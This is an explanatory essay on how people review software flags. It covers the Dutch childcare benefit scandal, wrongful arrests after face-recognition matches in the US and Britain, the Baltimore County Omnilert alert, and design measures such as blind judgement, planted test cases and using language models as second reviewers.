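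The ministry defended the model on the grounds that it never decided whether someone was entitled to a benefit and was meant to catch mistakes before they grew into large debts. This was a reasonable aim for a benefit paid in advance. But the deputy minister conceded that the checks had often produced large debts themselves, because Toeslagen applied the law so strictly. Toeslagen had evaluated the model's technical performance and the money it brought in, but had not sufficiently evaluated whether it served its purpose. The anti-fraud work had to pay for itself, which, according to Amnesty International, gave officials an incentive to recover as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

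Officials could also say that the courts agreed with them. When parents appealed, the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, ruled for years that the law required them to repay everything. In October 2019 it held that Toeslagen could take the circumstances into account, although the law's wording on this point had not changed. In 2021 the court acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long, and its chairman apologised. It had wanted to apply the law consistently and had believed there was no room for exceptions.

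### The inquiries, the fines and compensation

The first parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. It found that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. The government resigned on 15 January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government. Also in January 2021, prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

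A second inquiry, into the wider fight against benefit fraud, published *Blind to People and the Law* in February 2024. It found structural failings in how agencies selected people by risk, which had led to unequal treatment and violations of privacy. It also warned that a similar scandal could happen again, because the government, parliament and the courts had not changed enough.

In December 2021, the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for the way it had used nationality data, as the IT magazine Computable reports. In April 2022, it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million for the FSV. The following month, the government acknowledged institutional racism at the tax authority.

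The government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000, and more to those who could show greater losses. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had been paid. By 2025 about 70,000 had applied, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Assessing each family's losses has taken much longer than paying the fixed sum. In 2025 the government was aiming to finish the payments by the end of 2027, so some parents are still waiting in 2026 to be compensated for decisions Toeslagen made more than ten years ago.

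## Turning a face match into an arrest

Toeslagen hid the risk score from the officials who reviewed its flags, whereas a detective who requests a face search gets a name and a photograph, sometimes with a percentage attached. The detective then has to decide whether this is the culprit or a stranger who looks like them. Police policies in Britain and the United States generally treat the result as a lead and require other evidence before an arrest. In most of the known wrongful arrests, police compared the two faces themselves or showed the suspect's photograph to a witness before making the arrest, but the resemblance that had produced the false match also misled the officer or witness.

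Robert Dillon's case shows this at every step. Dillon, a crabber in Fort Myers, Florida, sued the police in 2026, and his *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes the investigation from the camera footage to his jailing. It gives only his side, so the statements below about what officers did or knew in his case are allegations.

### From a camera still to a name

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The restaurant's cameras recorded him. An officer used a phone to photograph the footage on a computer screen, and Dillon believes the police searched with these photographs instead of a copy of the video. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

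The picture of the unknown person is called the probe image. Training materials for FACES, a face database that police share across Florida, warn that poor images make the results less reliable. But Jacksonville Beach's written policy set no minimum image quality and didn't ask officers to consider quality at all.

FACES held over 38.5 million images in 2022. At the error rate in the earlier national gallery example, its candidate list would include about four innocent lookalikes. A detective who sees several candidates knows that most must be innocent. The detective in Dillon's case, Scott O'Connell, apparently saw only one. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had run the search, and a sergeant there emailed him that it had produced "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The 93% measured resemblance, not the chance that Dillon was the man they were looking for. Dillon believes the sergeant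 left out the number of candidates, their scores and the poor quality of the images, and there is no sign that O'Connell asked about them.

Someone has to choose a name from the system's list of possible matches. In Britain, a trained operator does this and the investigating officer then checks the choice, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023). This should remove some false matches, but the officer's agreement is not separate evidence, because both people compared the same two faces.

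In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at home in Southampton over a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police told the Guardian that officers had made their own visual assessment after facial recognition software found the match. Choudhury said the man in the footage looked about ten years younger.

### Checking the lead

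O'Connell had good reasons to doubt the match. He phoned Dillon the day he received it, and Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied that he was convinced Dillon was the suspect. The restaurant's manager had already told O'Connell that the suspect was a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. In January 2024 O'Connell asked for number plate records for Dillon's two vehicles. No plate reader in the county had recorded either vehicle on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

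This evidence should have greatly lowered the odds that Dillon was the culprit, though it doesn't prove his innocence, since a man can travel in someone else's car. Suppose the match gave him a 21% chance of being the culprit, as in the earlier face search example, or odds of about 0.26. If the plate readers would have recorded a guilty man's car 70% of the time, finding no record multiplies the odds by 0.3. Suppose also that 1% of the restaurant's regular customers live 300 miles away, compared with a third of the innocent lookalikes in a statewide gallery. That multiplies the odds by another 0.03, and the chance that Dillon is the culprit falls to about 0.2%. These figures are invented, but even with much more cautious ones, the chance would be too low to justify an arrest.

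Other evidence might have identified the real culprit. The man collected his food without ordering at the counter, so he probably ordered online or through an app, which would have stored a phone number, an email address or payment details. Dillon alleges that nobody asked McDonald's for these records or looked for clearer footage from the man's earlier visits.

The department's policy described search results as "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination". It didn't specify what evidence that determination needed, so O'Connell could have believed he was following the policy when he ordered a photo line-up.

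### Why a witness can repeat the software's mistake

More than two months after the incident, an officer showed the manager six photographs. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. She knew the man by sight, but she had been busy that night and had not heard everything he said to the girl. The police never showed the girl the photographs.

A line-up of a suspect and five innocent fillers is a useful test if the police suspect him for some reason other than his face. Suppose they found his fingerprints in a burgled shop where he had once been a customer. If he is innocent, he probably looks no more like the burglar than the fillers do, and a mistaken witness will choose him about one time in six.

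A face search, by contrast, picks an innocent person out of millions because he looks like the culprit. The police then choose lineup fillers who look like him, but the fillers will usually look less like the culprit than he does. A witness's good memory may not protect him, because someone who remembers the culprit's face fairly well, but not well enough to tell the two men apart, has more reason to choose the lookalike than someone who hardly remembers it.

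Suppose police hold 100 line-ups after face searches, and half of the suspects are guilty. At the rates in the experiment by Argueta and colleagues, witnesses would pick about 27 of the 50 guilty suspects and 10 of the 50 innocent ones. Both the software and a witness would seem to have identified these 37 people, yet more than a quarter of them would be innocent. If police instead checked whose phone had been near the scene, and this was true of 90% of culprits and 1% of innocent candidates, as assumed earlier, they would find 45 guilty people and probably no more than one innocent person.

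Police could make such line-ups fairer by taking the fillers from the same candidate list and choosing people who couldn't have committed the crime, for instance because they were in prison at the time. The suspect would then stand out less, but the witness would still be judging a resemblance. Evidence of where the suspect was, or of what they bought or touched, is better because it doesn't depend on their face.

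Dillon's lawyers say line-ups of this kind were used in more than half of the known wrongful arrests in the United States. In one case, a carjacking victim in Detroit picked out Porcha Woodruff in February 2023. She was eight months pregnant, and police held her for 10 hours, according to SAN's *Judge dismisses claim after facial recognition led to wrongful arrest*. The witness was the victim, so the problem is not limited to bystanders who barely saw the crime.

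### Robert Williams and Detroit's new rules

Detroit police had already made this mistake with Robert Williams. In October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The police sent a still from the security video to the Michigan State Police, whose examiner picked an old driving licence photograph of Williams from a list of 243 candidates. The examiner's report warned in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest.

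A detective then showed a photo line-up to a security contractor who had only seen the theft on video. She picked Williams. The software, the examiner and the contractor had all compared Williams's licence photograph with a face from the same footage, and nobody had checked where Williams was that day. He had been driving home from work and had posted a video from his car at about the time of the theft.

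Police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face to show that he was not the man in it. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Police there may no longer arrest someone based only on a face search, or on a face search followed directly by a line-up. After a face search, they may not hold a line-up until they have independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's weaknesses and audit every case since 2017 in which police used a face search to get an arrest warrant. The federal court kept the power to enforce the agreement for four years.

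The rule on line-ups is the most valuable part, because a ban on arrests based only on a match would not have helped Williams or Dillon. In both cases the police could point to a witness. Much still depends on what Detroit's officers accept as independent evidence. A similar build or haircut would add little, since an officer who notices it is comparing the suspect with the footage again.

### The warrant and the arrest

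O'Connell's investigation of Dillon stopped for six months after the line-up. On 31 July 2024 he applied for a warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. The application presented the 93% match and the manager's choice as if each supported the other. It left out the plate search, the phone call, the distance to Dillon's home and the manager's statement that the culprit was a regular, so the judge could not weigh any of them.

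Some officers have not told the court that they used a face search. Police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid in November 2022 on a warrant from Louisiana, where he had never been. The detective's application attributed the identification to a "credible source", which was face recognition software. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail after police in Maryland concealed a false match from the court, according to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. A judge who doesn't know about a search can't ask how good the image was or who else was on the list of possible matches.

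The officer who makes the arrest may not know either. A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. When Dillon and his wife protested, the deputy said that the investigation was "all Jacksonville". Dillon spent the night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest. T.K. Waters, the Jacksonville sheriff, has since said of any officer who offered a face search as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office".

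Distance did far more harm to Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. In the spring of 2025, a woman with a fake military identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from banks in the Fargo area of North Dakota. A face search returned Lipps as a possible match. According to court papers reported by the local broadcaster WDAY, a Fargo detective looked at her driving licence and social media photographs and concluded that her face, build and hair matched those of the woman in the footage. As in the Williams case, the detective was only repeating the software's comparison.

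US marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025 while she was looking after children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. Her lawyer there obtained her bank records, which showed she was in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, when the fraud took place. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December. She had been in jail for more than five months, and said she had lost her home, her car and her dog. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) mentions that the city of Fargo now faces a lawsuit over the arrest.

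A search of a national gallery will often return lookalikes who live far from the crime. If the suspect in a local bank theft lives 1,200 miles away, police have reason to doubt the match and check travel or bank records. But the distance can instead keep an innocent person in jail longer, because one police force holds the suspect while another investigates the crime, and the investigators may not speak to the suspect for months.

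### How often police skip the checks

These cases are known because the people in them fought back, so they may not be typical. The Washington Post looked for others in police records, and in January 2025 it reported on 23 departments with detailed records of their face searches. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a software match with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy. The reporters also reviewed the eight wrongful arrests known at the time and found that basic police work, such as checking an alibi, would probably have cleared most of those people before they were arrested.

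The investigation shows that written policies often fail to stop officers from making an arrest on a match alone. The 23 departments were not a random sample, so the figures don't mean that two-thirds of American police forces do this. Many of the people arrested may have been guilty.

British inspectors reached a similar but milder conclusion. After the National Physical Laboratory found bias in the software for the national database, the Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used it. The inspectorate published its report on retrospective searches on 11 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, inspectors found that some investigators did not know that results were intelligence, not evidence. Some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it,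 and in a small number of cases heavy reliance on the software led to inappropriate action. Some users searched with blurred images or images containing several faces.

Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. Anyone whose photograph stays in the gallery can come up as a candidate in any later search, so keeping these photographs exposes people to a risk of false matches that they should not face. Choudhury's photograph came from a 2021 arrest that had not led to a charge.

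Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, welcomed the inspectorate's acknowledgement of the technology's "exciting possibilities". Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch called the finding that officers treated results as evidence "alarming". The inspectors want a clearer legal framework and stronger national standards, because the law has not kept up with the technology.

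### How many wrongful arrests there have been

Dillon's lawyers counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States by July 2026, the same number ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* gave in June. The true number must be higher, because the complaint's list omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024 after a false match.

Cases also take a long time to become public. Police in St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, but the press first reported it in January 2025. Kimberlee Williams's arrest became public after almost five years. If such delays are common, many of the wrongful arrests of 2024 and 2025 are still unknown.

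Some mistaken matches may never become known, because a suspect who isn't told about the search has no reason to blame it. In other cases, it can't be determined whether the match was wrong. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale, maintained that the software had picked the wrong man, but he could not get enough information about the search to challenge it.

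A useful error rate would be the share of arrests following a face search in which the person arrested was innocent. To calculate it, police would have to record each search, whether it produced a lead, whether they made an arrest based on that lead, and how the case ended. They rarely keep these records together. Dividing the 15 wrongful arrests by the number of searches would give a tiny and meaningless rate, because 15 is only a minimum and most searches never lead to an arrest at all.

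The British figures don't show how many searches led to wrongful arrests. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. If one in 1,000 of the searches with a possible match had led to a wrongful arrest, there would have been about 216 wrongful arrests that year. The inspectors also found that police did not always log their searches. The data protection regulator's audits found a need for clearer records too, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

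Police Scotland's 4,006 searches in 2023–24 led to 81 positive matches or leads, about 2%, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. This figure can't be compared with the 74%, because it counts only leads that staff thought worth passing on, while the 74% counts anything the software returned. Neither figure shows how many of the leads were correct.

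### The police case for face searches

Police value the searches because they are fast. According to the Home Office's 2023 factsheet, they cut the time needed to identify a suspect from about 14 days to minutes. The factsheet gives the example of Craig Walters, who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. A retrospective search identified him, and South Wales Police arrested him within 48 hours. He is now serving a life sentence. In a later case from a Home Office factsheet, a burglar pleaded guilty and received a sentence of seven years and one month. The police also use face searches to find missing people and identify the dead.

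The searches clearly help catch dangerous people, some of whom might otherwise have attacked someone else. Success stories can't show how often this happens, or how many of the culprits the police would have found anyway. But the alternatives also produce mistakes. Detectives without the software circulate stills among colleagues and ask whether anyone knows the face, and nobody counts the resulting wrongful arrests.

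Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (2025) that the technology is too dangerous in police hands even if it is fully accurate. That objection concerns surveillance more than false matches. The wrongful arrests are a weaker argument for a ban, because police could have prevented several of them by checking bank records, plate readers or phone data, while still using face matches as leads. Such checks would rarely have let a culprit like Walters escape, since a guilty person is likely to leave other traces.

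However, pressure to use the tool more could make its leads less reliable. In 2025 the same British inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and to run one before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. This will solve some crimes that police would have abandoned. It will also add searches that use poorer images or seek culprits who are less likely to be in the gallery, so a smaller share of the candidates will be correct. Investigators would need to check each candidate more carefully.

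### What the courts have decided

American police need probable cause for an arrest, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the person committed a crime. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, considered whether a face match is enough. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer.

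Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", ID Tech reports. He also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right. He saw good reason to think no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The ruling lets the case go ahead but does not decide what happened, because a judge considering a request to dismiss a lawsuit assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true.

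Porcha Woodruff lost her lawsuit in August 2025, even though the match in her case was also wrong. Judge Judith Levy found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the Detroit officer lacked probable cause. The officer was not immediately aware of any evidence ruling Woodruff out as an accomplice in the carjacking, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). Her lawyer, who planned to appeal, said that investigators should have kept looking.

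The two rulings are compatible, because the carjacking victim had picked Woodruff from a line-up, while Osorio alleges that Kilmer had only the match. Under these rulings, an officer may have to pay damages for arresting someone on a match alone, but may avoid them by first showing the lookalike to a witness, even though the witness's pick adds much less evidence than it seems to. In the example of 100 line-ups, 73% of the people whom witnesses picked were guilty, which would pass the 51% threshold that Cohen and colleagues use for probable cause. But the earlier candidate who started at 21% would reach only 41% after being picked. An officer rarely knows which situation applies. Detroit's rule avoids the problem by requiring independent evidence first.

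A hidden facial recognition search put an Ohio murder case at risk. A man shot Blake Story in Cleveland on 14 February 2024. Six days later, a detective saw someone enter a shop. The person had the same build, hairstyle, clothing and walk as the gunman in the security footage. Police had the shop's video searched with Clearview AI, which compares faces with photographs from the internet. The search returned several people, and police focused on one of them, Qeyeon Tolbert. They got a warrant to search his home and found a gun that they said was the murder weapon.

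The police had not told the judge about the face search or the other candidates. A trial judge therefore barred prosecutors from using the gun as evidence, and they appealed. The prosecution argued that the police had not relied on the software alone. Tolbert's lawyer replied that the police had no DNA, witness or gunshot residue, and no phone record that placed him near the shooting, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*.

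The face search could at best identify the man in the shop. The detective relied on his build, clothes and walk to judge that he was also the gunman, according to Gizmodo's *Police use of facial recognition backfires in murder case*. Even if each identification had a 70% chance of being right, the chance that both were right would be 49%. A judge who knew this might have asked for more evidence before signing the warrant. If the police had supplied it, they could have searched the same home lawfully and used the gun in court.

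## Designing the review and the right to challenge

Police reviewed the matches that led to the arrests of Robert Williams, Robert Dillon and Angela Lipps, but the reviewers already knew whom the software had picked. An agency can choose what its reviewers see, in what order, and what they must do before confirming a flag. Researchers have tested few of these choices on detectives or benefits investigators, and most of the evidence comes from volunteers, doctors, forensic examiners and airport screeners.

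### Judging the case before seeing the flag

An official who records a judgement before seeing the software's answer can't base that judgement on it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 online volunteers, who chose ingredients to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. A simulated AI gave them advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some volunteers had to decide before seeing the advice, while others had to wait or ask for it. Overall, these volunteers followed bad advice less often than those who saw the advice immediately with an explanation, but volunteers tended to dislike the versions that worked best.

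In another experiment, radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggestion in view. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Forensic examiners have faced the same problem. In 2004 the FBI searched its database for a fingerprint from a bag of detonators linked to the Madrid train bombings. The software returned 20 candidates, and an examiner matched the print to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI examiners had begun to see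 details of Mayfield's print in the blurred one from Madrid.

The psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues later gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a past case, but said it was the pair mistakenly matched in the Madrid case. Four of the five no longer called it a match. Dror and others have since promoted sequential unmasking, in which the examiner describes the crime-scene print in writing before seeing the suspect's. Any later change to the description stays on record.

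Police could do the same with face searches. Before seeing any candidates, an officer would write down the apparent age of the person in the still, any scars, and which parts of the face are too blurred to judge. A written age estimate might have helped Alvi Choudhury, who said the burglar looked much younger than he did. Writing the description takes a few minutes per case, but there is little direct evidence of how many wrong matches it prevents.

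The method fails if officials can guess the hidden answer, as Toeslagen's could.

### Mixing in cases the software did not flag

Britain's DWP deals with this by adding randomly chosen requests to the flagged ones. The closest test of the idea is a 1987 study in which Larry Miller asked students trained in hair comparison to compare hairs from a crime scene with a suspect's. About 30% of their conclusions were wrong when they knew which sample was the suspect's, compared with about 4% when they had to pick from several people's samples without knowing whose was whose.

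Suppose a benefits office mixes 100 flagged claims, 25 of them fraudulent, with 100 random claims, two of them fraudulent. An official who opens a file then has a 13.5% chance of finding fraud instead of 25%, and so has less reason to expect it. The random claims also serve as an audit sample. But the office has twice as many files to review, and half belong to people nobody had a reason to suspect, so the review should use only records the office already holds.

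Lowering the share of fraud cases in the review pile may also make officials miss more fraud. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Random cases don't work for face searches, because a random face looks nothing like the suspect. Police can instead remove the scores from the candidate list and shuffle it, and shuffling takes almost no effort. In a study that provides some of the best evidence from real casework, Dror and colleagues changed where the true match appeared in the database search results given to 23 fingerprint examiners. The examiners were more likely to miss the match when it was far down the list, and their false identifications tended to be of prints near the top.

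### Showing a reason and a track record instead of a score

A bare score gives an official nothing to check, and an explanation helps only if the official can verify it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites an experiment with language models in which people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

In the Child Benefit scheme, a useful screen might have read: "Airline data show a flight out of Belfast on 3 July and no flight back. Of every 100 families suspended on this evidence, 59 were still eligible." The first sentence gives the official a fact to check against payroll or school records. The second gives the share of similar flags that were wrong, which is one minus the PPV. The office can still ask for an independent judgement before showing this screen.

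A positive predictive value (PPV) describes a group of flags and doesn't show whether a particular flag is correct. An official who reads that 25% of flags are correct might clear three-quarters of them to match the figure, and one who reads 95% might stop checking them. The experiments on explanations mostly used volunteers, and almost nobody has tested whether showing officials the PPV improves their decisions.

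### Requiring a written search for evidence of innocence

An agency can also require officials to write down what would show that the person is innocent, and then look for it. Barbara O'Brien tested part of this with volunteers who read a police file. Those who named a suspect early became biased towards that person's guilt, but less so if they also had to write down why they might be wrong. Naming other possible suspects didn't help. In England and Wales, investigators already have a legal duty to follow reasonable lines of inquiry, whether they point towards or away from a suspect.

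Lumbroso proposes recording, for every important decision, what would have changed it, stated so that someone else can test it. For a Child Benefit claim, the official might write, "I would clear this claim if the parent was on a British payroll in August", and then check the payroll. In Dillon's case, a form asking for evidence of innocence would have had an obvious place for the facts the warrant application left out.

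At ten minutes a case, the search would take about 10,800 hours for the 65,000 flags in the main benefits example. If it fails, the likely reason is that busy officials paste in "no evidence of innocence found". Officials should therefore list on the form which records they searched and what they found in each, so that a supervisor can repeat some of the searches.

### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose two officials review each flag, each catches 60% of the false ones, and the agency drops a flag if either official rejects it. If their errors are independent, both miss 40% of 40%, so 16% of the false flags slip through. If they always miss the same ones, 40% slip through and the second official has added nothing. Between these extremes, the share is

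0.16 + 0.24 × correlation

where a correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical.

The table applies this to the 49,000 false and 16,000 correct flags in the benefits example. It assumes that each official also wrongly rejects 10% of the correct flags.

| | False flags left | Correct flags left | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 19,600 | 14,400 | 42% |
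| Two, unrelated errors | 7,840 | 12,960 | 62% |
| Two, correlation of 0.21 | 10,310 | 13,262 | 56% |
| Two, identical errors | 19,600 | 14,400 | 42% |

Two reviewers are more likely to make the same mistake when the second knows the first one's conclusion. The examiners who checked the Madrid fingerprint knew that a colleague had already matched it to Mayfield. Hiding only the software's output is not enough, because people's opinions also mislead reviewers. In a medical experiment cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whether they were told it came from an AI or a person. Even reviewers who never speak to each other will share some errors if they see the same blurred still. An agency could reduce these shared errors by giving one reviewer the image and the other the phone or travel records.

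The rule for disagreements matters as much as the number of reviewers. Many offices let one official confirm a flag but require a supervisor's approval to dismiss it, as Allegheny County did for its highest-risk cases. If two reviewers must agree before the office drops a flag, and their errors are independent, 64% of the false flags remain, which is more than with one reviewer.

### Using an AI model as the reviewer

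A language model used as the second reviewer can also be swayed by what it reads in a file. Agencies will be tempted to use one anyway, because it can read files far faster than an official can. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier screening step can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. Suppressing this influence also removed some helpful corrections, so a model told to ignore the earlier result may miss useful information.

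The effect of a false claim depends on whether it reassures or raises an alarm. *Trusting the Tool* tested eleven configurations of language models on computer code accompanied by notes from a security tool, some of them false. When the models were falsely told that a safety check was present, they found up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws. When they were falsely told that a check was missing, they often looked for it and found it. One model correctly cleared 79% of the repaired code after such a false alarm, compared with 67% after true notes.

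This is encouraging for reviewing flags, since a flag is a kind of alarm. But the models could disprove the false notes using only the code, whereas the payslip that would clear a claimant may be held by an employer and missing from the benefits file. The file also contains reassuring statements, such as "notice delivered" or "employer contacted", and a model that accepts them without checking could confirm a debt against someone who never received the notice.

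Adding more models helps less than it seems to, because they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The number of independent judges to which a panel is equivalent is

number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

which gives about 3.5 for these ten. The correlation was even higher among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were worth about two independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, that should have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test.

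*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing models from different families does not by itself solve the problem. Panels drawn from a single family were even worse, with correlations of at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 models. Two reviewers with a correlation of 0.94 would let through 39% of the false flags in the example above, almost as many as one reviewer alone.

Shared errors are especially common where the first system is most confident. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a specialised model that graded the same material. On a sample of the specialised model's most confident mistakes, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected by chance. An agency that treats a second model's agreement as confirmation would therefore be least likely to catch errors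 in the flags that look most certain.

A model is more useful for checking specific facts than for endorsing a flag. In *Trusting the Tool*, telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Checking each note separately, then showing the model which ones were false, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when it was given false reassurances. The gain for a second model was smaller and may have been due to chance. A benefits office could ask a model whether any payroll record shows the claimant working in Britain in August, and have an official look at any record it finds. None of these experiments used real benefits or police files, so an agency would have to test the model on its own closed cases first.

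### Planting test cases

Airport scanners sometimes insert an image of a gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener misses it, the machine alerts them. The inserted images measure how many weapons the screener catches and keep the screener looking for something they would otherwise almost never see.

A benefits office could plant closed cases in which investigators found the claimant honest among the flags its officials review, with the names and dates changed. If officials correctly cleared 30 of 50 such cases, the office would estimate that they catch about 60% of false flags, give or take roughly 13 points. It should also plant proven frauds, or officials could get a perfect score by clearing everyone.

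The method of planting test cases comes from aviation, and some forensic laboratories also slip mock cases into their examiners' work. It fails if staff recognise the planted files, or if the office uses only cases that were easy to resolve. The office must also intercept the test results so that no real person receives a letter because of them.

### Giving reviewers time and authority

None of these designs will work if officials have no time to use them. Reviewing 65,000 flags for half an hour each would take 32,500 hours, or about 20 full-time officials for a year. With only five officials, each flag would get about seven minutes. An office with so few reviewers would do better to raise the threshold and review fewer flags properly.

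Reviewers also need the power to stop a process the software has started. In 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS points out that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

Penalties and targets can undermine that power by making it safer to confirm a doubtful flag than to dismiss it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, and Linda Skitka and colleagues found in a later flight simulation that students made fewer errors of this kind when they were accountable for their accuracy. An agency could assess staff by how well they judge planted cases instead of by how much money they recover, and promise not to punish them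 if someone they cleared in good faith later proves guilty. However, there are no good trials of such a promise in benefits offices.

### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

A reviewer can make the right decision and still fail to protect anyone if the decision doesn't reach the people who act on the flag. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School in Maryland when Omnilert, the AI software the school system used to search camera footage for guns, flagged the object in his hand.

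Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issued the alert.
- 7:05–7:06 p.m.: Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
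- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Police drew their guns on Allen. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that he and three other students sued in November 2026, alleging that officers made them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. The students also allege that the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%.

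According to The Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that fifteen people had received the alert. The principal opened it from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image, and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general noted that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation, and recommended a review of how many people receive alerts, a single app that shows everyone the same display, and training twice a year.

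The reviewers reached the right answer in only two minutes. But the school system also sent alerts to principals "for awareness", so someone with no role in the review received an alarming picture and could summon armed police. Training may help, but a safer design would replace the picture with the word "cancelled" as soon as reviewers reject an alert. Police dispatchers could also check an alert's status before sending anyone.

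Omnilert's staff filter out 96% of the objects the software flags, according to Matthews. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools over two years required a call to the police, which is fewer than 4 in 10,000 of the original flags. Some of the rest showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were mistakes. Such a low rate is acceptable when a flag only prompts someone to look at a picture.

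Waiting also has risks, and Omnilert faces another lawsuit over a fatal school shooting in Nashville, where its system allegedly failed to detect the gun. But in Baltimore County the check was already finished when the principal called. The students allege that the schools had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). They want a court to bar the district and police from using the system until better verification and training are in place.

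### Notice, evidence and appeal

The Kenwood students had no chance to respond to the alert before the police arrived. A benefits office usually has weeks, and can give people that chance before it acts against them.

A useful notice states that software selected the case, which fact led to the selection and what evidence would settle the matter. For example: "Airline records show that you left Belfast on 3 July and show no return flight. If you came home another way, a payslip or a letter from your child's school will confirm it." The notice should also include a phone number and explain what happens next. If the person does not reply, the agency should try another address or another source of evidence, because in Robodebt a person's failure to reply did not prove that they owed money.

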